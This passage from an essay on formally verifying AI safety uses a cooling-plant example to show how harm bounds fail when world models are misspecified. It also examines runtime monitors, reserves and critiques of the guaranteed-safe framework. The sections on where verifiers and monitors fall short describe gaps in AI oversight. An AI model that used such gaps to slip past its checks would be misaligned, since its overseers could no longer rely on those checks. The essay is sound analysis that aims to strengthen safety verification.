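A *credal neural network* gives a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For slow pumping, it might put the probability that the plant becomes hot between 0.004 and 0.03. Developers can train a network to output such bounds directly, or take the lowest and highest probabilities from an ensemble.

The bounds could then go into an interval MDP, which a verifier can check in polynomial time. With a 50% chance of damage in a hot plant, the highest probability of harm would be 0.015, and the verifier would reject the action. This calculation is sound only if the true transition probabilities lie within the bounds. A network that outputs a credal set can still learn bounds that are too narrow where data are sparse. Held-out data can reveal this, but estimating a transition probability takes repeated trials of the same action in similar states, which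 the engineers want to avoid when the action is dangerous.

### The scale of verification so far

Exact worst-case methods can handle large models that are written out in full. In 2013, Puggelli and colleagues' method handled about two million states and transitions within an hour, and faster computers and solvers should have raised that figure since. Sampling has handled models with hundreds of thousands of states. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues tested the plausible-set rule only on the exploding bandit, which has 1,024 models.

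Learned world models have many more states. Ten sensor readings, each rounded to one of 100 values, give 10²⁰ possible states, and a camera image gives far more. Delgrange describes *safe policy improvement*, which accepts a new policy only if it is certified to be better than the old one under every plausible model. It works when a table can list all the states, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to more general environments.

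Delgrange proposes learning a small, finite model whose error can be measured, and verifying that model instead. In a related proposal, a language model would write world models as short programs for a model checker and revise them when the checker finds a problem. Both proposals are parts of a research agenda. Even when the error can be measured, it still has to be small. If the finite model's distribution over next states is wrong by at most 0.0001 in total probability at each step, the probability of harm over 100 steps could be 0.01 higher than calculated, which is the cooling plant's entire limit.

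## When the true environment is in none of the models

In all four models of the cooling plant, a hot plant suffers damage half the time. Suppose the true environment is instead a fifth model, which none of the engineers thought of. In model 5, slow pumping always makes the plant hot, and a hot plant suffers damage nine times in ten, so the proposed action has a harm probability of 0.9. The engineers' list is then *misspecified*, meaning that it doesn't include the true environment.

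Leaving model 5 off the list gives it a prior weight of zero, and its weight stays at zero even if it predicted the logs better than all the others. Every rule gives the same result as before:

| Rule | What the guarantee assumes about the true model | Harm probability reported |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | It is in the declared set | 0.5 |
| Posterior average | It has positive prior weight | 0.0086 |
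| Plausible set, δ = 0.05 | Its prior weight is above α/δ | 0.02 |
| Credal set, prior 5% contaminated | Some prior in the set gives it a reasonable weight | 0.0096 |
| Random sample of 100 | It comes from the sampled distribution | 0.02 or 0.5, depending on the draw |

All these figures are too low. The worst case and the plausible set still lead to a rejection, but only because of models 3 and 4. After two more sets of logs like the first, the bound from the plausible set would fall to 0.004, and the verifier would approve an action that nearly always ruins the plant. The posterior weights don't reveal this problem, because they depend only on how well the four models predicted the logs relative to each other, not on whether any of them predicted the logs well.

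The worst-case rule works in slightly more cases than the table shows, because its bound holds if the set contains any model at least as harmful as the true environment, even if the true environment itself is missing. Here, a model in which slow pumping always causes damage would have been enough. But if an AI system searches through many policies, the set needs such a model for each of them.

### Updating towards the nearest model

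When the truth is missing from a finite list, independent data move the posterior towards the listed models that are nearest to it. The distance is the *relative entropy*. If P\*(*z*) is the true probability of an observation *z*, the relative entropy of model *m* is

Σ P\*(*z*) · ln( P\*(*z*) / P(*z* | *m*) ), with the sum over all observations *z*.

A model's relative entropy is zero if it gets every probability right. With each observation, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' weights changes on average by the difference between their relative entropies. Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence result for independent data can be adapted by replacing the true model with the nearest ones, meaning those with the lowest relative entropy. But the resulting harm bound applies to the nearest model, which may be wrong about harm.

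Suppose that at another plant each hour of slow pumping leaves the equipment cool, warm or damaged, and the engineers have two models:

| | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Warm | 0.29 | 0.299 | 0.49 |
| Damaged | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.041 | 0.084 |

Model A is almost right about ordinary hours but understates the risk of damage by a factor of 20. Model B has the correct risk but predicts temperatures poorly. Model A is nearer to the truth overall, so if the two start with equal weights, after 200 hours of typical data model A has about 5,000 times the weight of model B. The average harm probability is then about 0.001, well within a limit of 0.01, but the true probability is 0.02. With δ = 0.05, the plausible set drops model B after about 85 hours, so it also wrongly puts the risk within the limit. The worst case over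 both models is still 0.02, which is correct.

The record contains strong evidence against model A. About four of the 200 hours would end in damage, and under model A the chance of four or more is about one in 18,000. Bayes' rule still favours model A because the only alternative is model B, whose worse fit to the ordinary hours outweighs its better fit to the damaged ones. Engineers should therefore check whether the leading model fits the data, as well as whether it fits better than the alternatives.

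Such a check is much weaker for very rare harms, because relative entropy weights each error by how often the event occurs, regardless of how much the event matters. If a harm has a one-in-10,000 chance and a model puts it at one in 10 million, the error adds only about 0.0006 to the relative entropy per observation. Putting the chance of a warm hour at 0.50 when it is 0.52 adds more, about 0.0008.

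### When updating moves away from the nearest model

With more flexible models, the posterior may not even settle near the best one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014; shorter journal version, 2017) shows this with ordinary linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. The models used from 0 to 50 of the available inputs, or up to 100 in a second test, but only the first four inputs mattered.

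In one version of the experiment, the models' assumptions were correct. In the other, a coin toss decided whether each data point was "easy", with every input and the output exactly zero, or had twice the usual noise variance. The overall noise was the same as before, but the models' assumption of equal noise everywhere was now false. The four-input model could still represent the correct relationship and the correct average noise, and no other model was closer to the truth.

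When the assumptions were correct, Bayesian updating did very well, and adding another 50 useless inputs made no difference. When they were wrong, the posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, predicted poorly and was overconfident about its accuracy. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed more data with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign that it would never recover with unlimited inputs, though they do not prove it. They also describe their test case as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. Easy points may not be unusual in practice, though, since a plant's logs could contain thousands of idle hours in which the sensor readings barely change.

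Their remedy is to learn more slowly by raising the probability of the data to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. *SafeBayes* chooses η by testing how well models drawn from each earlier posterior would have predicted the next data point. In the experiments, it did far better than standard updating when the models were wrong and only slightly worse when they were right.

For the cooling plant with its original four models, η = 0.4 would reduce the evidence for model 1 over model 4 from 60:1 to about 5:1. The average harm would rise from 0.0086 to 0.046, and the verifier would reject the action. But slower learning can't give weight to model 5, whose weight starts at zero. At the second plant, it would only delay the posterior's convergence on model A, because SafeBayes is designed to bring the posterior to the nearest model, which at that plant is the dangerous one.

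### Allowing for a different distribution

The scenario approach needs another safeguard because the models encountered in use may come from a different distribution than the sample. Erdoğan and Iyengar (2006), in *Ambiguous chance constrained problems and robust optimization*, address this with an *ambiguity set*, which contains every distribution within a *Prohorov distance* β of the sampled one. Two distributions are within β of each other if we can pair their draws so that the two members of a pair differ by more than β with probability at most β.

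Their method requires a design to work for each sampled model and for everything within β of it. Suppose the design has *d* adjustable numbers, each constraint is convex, and δ is the permitted chance of a misleading sample. According to Erdoğan and Iyengar (2005), in *On two-stage convex chance constrained problems*, the best design fails on at most a share ε of cases, under every distribution in the ambiguity set, if the number of samples is at least

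(2*d* / (ε − β)) · ln(2 / (ε − β)) + (2 / (ε − β)) · ln(1/δ) + 2*d*.

Without ambiguity, the formula would have ε in place of ε − β. If β is as large as ε, no number of samples is enough.

The same reasoning gives a simpler bound for a policy that is already fixed. If all *N* widened samples pass, then with confidence *b* the share of failing models is at most

1 − (1 − *b*)^(1/*N*) + β.

A model encountered in use can fail only if the model paired with it in the sampled distribution fails the widened test or is more than β away from it. For 1,000 samples at 99.9 per cent confidence, the upper bound on the share of models that fail was 0.0069 without ambiguity. With β = 0.01, the bound rises to 0.0169, and more sampling cannot reduce it below 0.01.

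A *Wasserstein ball* limits the average distance instead. It contains every distribution reachable from the sampled one by moving probability an average distance of at most ρ. By Markov's inequality, at most a share ρ/*r* of the pairs can be more than *r* apart. A verifier that widens each sample by *r* therefore adds ρ/*r* to the bound instead of β. With ρ = 0.001 and *r* = 0.1, this again adds 0.01. A larger *r* adds less but makes the test harder to pass. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021) review related methods for when engineers have only a sample or a few summary figures, such as the mean.

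Neither theorem shows that β or ρ is large enough. The sample can't show this either, because it comes from the old distribution. Engineers can measure how much conditions have changed in the past, but a new kind of change may be larger. The distance also depends on how they describe the models. If the description consists of the chance of heating and the chance that a hot plant suffers damage, model 5 is 0.4 away from model 4. Widening every sample by 0.4 would make even model 1 fail. If the danger came from something outside the description, such as a corroded pipe, no radius would include it.

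### Partial models

A model that contains fewer claims can be wrong in fewer ways. In an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed-safe framework, one defender gives the example of a building picked at random on Earth. Any particular floor plan has a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. A verifier might similarly rely on a few claims that hold across many complete models. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are meant to express such claims.

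Suppose the cooling plant's engineers are confident only that slow pumping heats the plant with probability at most 0.04, and that damage requires heat. The probability of harm is then at most 0.04, twice the figure under model 3, whether a hot plant suffers damage 50% or 90% of the time. The bound is still wrong if model 5 is true, because the claim about heating is also false under that model. Without that claim, the bound would be 1.

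Partial models thus leave their remaining claims unproved, and the claims a verifier needs are often less certain than claims about doors and roofs. Partial models also have no theorem yet to match the one for complete models. Bengio and colleagues list bounds for partial explanations as an open problem. They compare such explanations to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, and hope that using partial explanations would remove the need for a prior that gives weight to one fully correct model.

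### A reserve for "none of these"

The engineers could also set aside a probability *r* that none of the listed models is true. In the worst case, harm is certain under every missing model. Bishop and colleagues' formula for a doubtful claim then bounds the harm probability by (1 − *r*) · *a* + *r*, where *a* is the average over the listed models. With *a* = 0.0086 and a reserve of 5 per cent, the bound is 0.058. The bound stays within the limit of 0.01 only if the reserve is at most 0.14 per cent. The worst-case rule can't use a reserve, because an unknown model with a harm probability of 1 would rule out every action. The plausible set has the same problem as long as the reserve has enough weight to belong to it.

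The reserve is hard to update on data because "none of these" makes no predictions. One could assign it some, such as that all outcomes are equally likely, so that it gains weight when every listed model predicts worse than a uniform guess. At the plant with models A and B, a reserve of 5 per cent would then typically shrink to about 0.005 per cent within 20 hours, because model A predicts temperatures far better than a uniform guess does and its error about damage hardly affects the comparison. Such a reserve can reveal gross errors in the models but not a hidden error about harm. Keeping the reserve fixed is safer, although the bound can then never fall below the reserve.

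Engineers could set the size of a fixed reserve from a track record. If they had drawn up lists of models for about 2,100 comparable plants and no list had omitted the true environment, they could be 95 per cent confident that such lists omit it less than 0.14 per cent of the time. Hardly any field has such a record, and a new kind of AI system has no comparable predecessors. In practice somebody will have to set the reserve by judgement, and at the cooling plant a difference of a tenth of a percentage point could change the verdict.

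### Checking the model during operation

After approving a system, a verifier can also keep comparing the world model with events. The defender in the online discussion suggests shutting the system down, or switching it to a safe mode, as soon as a prediction proves false. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and hand control to a backup before those assumptions fail. The backup has to meet only a smaller core specification.

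This works well if the model goes wrong in some harmless way first. A car's monitor may detect heavy snow long before the car skids. But at the cooling plant, the first sign of model 5 is a hot plant, which model 4 also predicts. The monitor can't detect from this that the list is incomplete, and damage follows nine times in ten.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Some critics think these gaps make the whole approach unrealistic. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its software was free of certain internal faults. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about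 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. The proof did not cover the rest of that risk, or the chance of a faulty transistor in the lander's computer.

Biology would be much harder. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data on its initial state, and a map of a millionth of a human brain already takes up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a perfect model, a buyer would have to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes.

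Part of this criticism targets a stronger claim than the framework makes. Dickson thinks its supporters promise failure rates of zero, but the framework also allows an upper bound on the probability of harm. A reader who replied to him points out that the proposal for DNA machines was also narrower, since it called for a proof that a machine can't make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a milder position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification as part of a portfolio but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim".

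Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model and gave three replies. First, a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. Second, an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans must be able to predict the world, which suggests that accurate models are possible. Third, every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, but a world model at least makes them explicit.

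The point about uncertainty holds only for errors that the model represents. The four models of the plant carefully accounted for uncertainty about heating, but not for uncertainty about what heat does. A reserve would cover the omission, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the guess about how large the reserve should be.

The argument from dangerous AI systems is weaker than it looks. To cause harm deliberately, a system only needs to predict that one plan will work, while a verifier has to account for every way harm could happen, including accidents. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that no human can audit.

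The claim about explicit assumptions is the strongest of the three. An outside reviewer could notice that all four models use the same figure of one half for damage and ask where it came from, which no reviewer could do if the assumption were implicit in training data. But writing down the assumptions does not reveal what the modelers left out, and the most dangerous assumption is often that nothing outside the models matters.

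Some strategies are less exposed to this problem than others. If the engineers slowed the pumps on an expendable copy of the plant, they would probably see the damage within an hour, even though nobody had thought of model 5. A physical test includes any mechanism present in the copy, even one missing from every model. But physical tests are poor at finding rare harms, and a proof may be the only practical way to put a strong bound on those. A verifier's approval is therefore worth more when trials of the real system support it.

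The reply works best for a claim such as "this machine will not make any sequence on this list", because the assumptions concern one device and inspectors can check most of them. For AI systems that act through people, a realistic reserve for what the models leave out would probably exceed any limit a regulator would accept.
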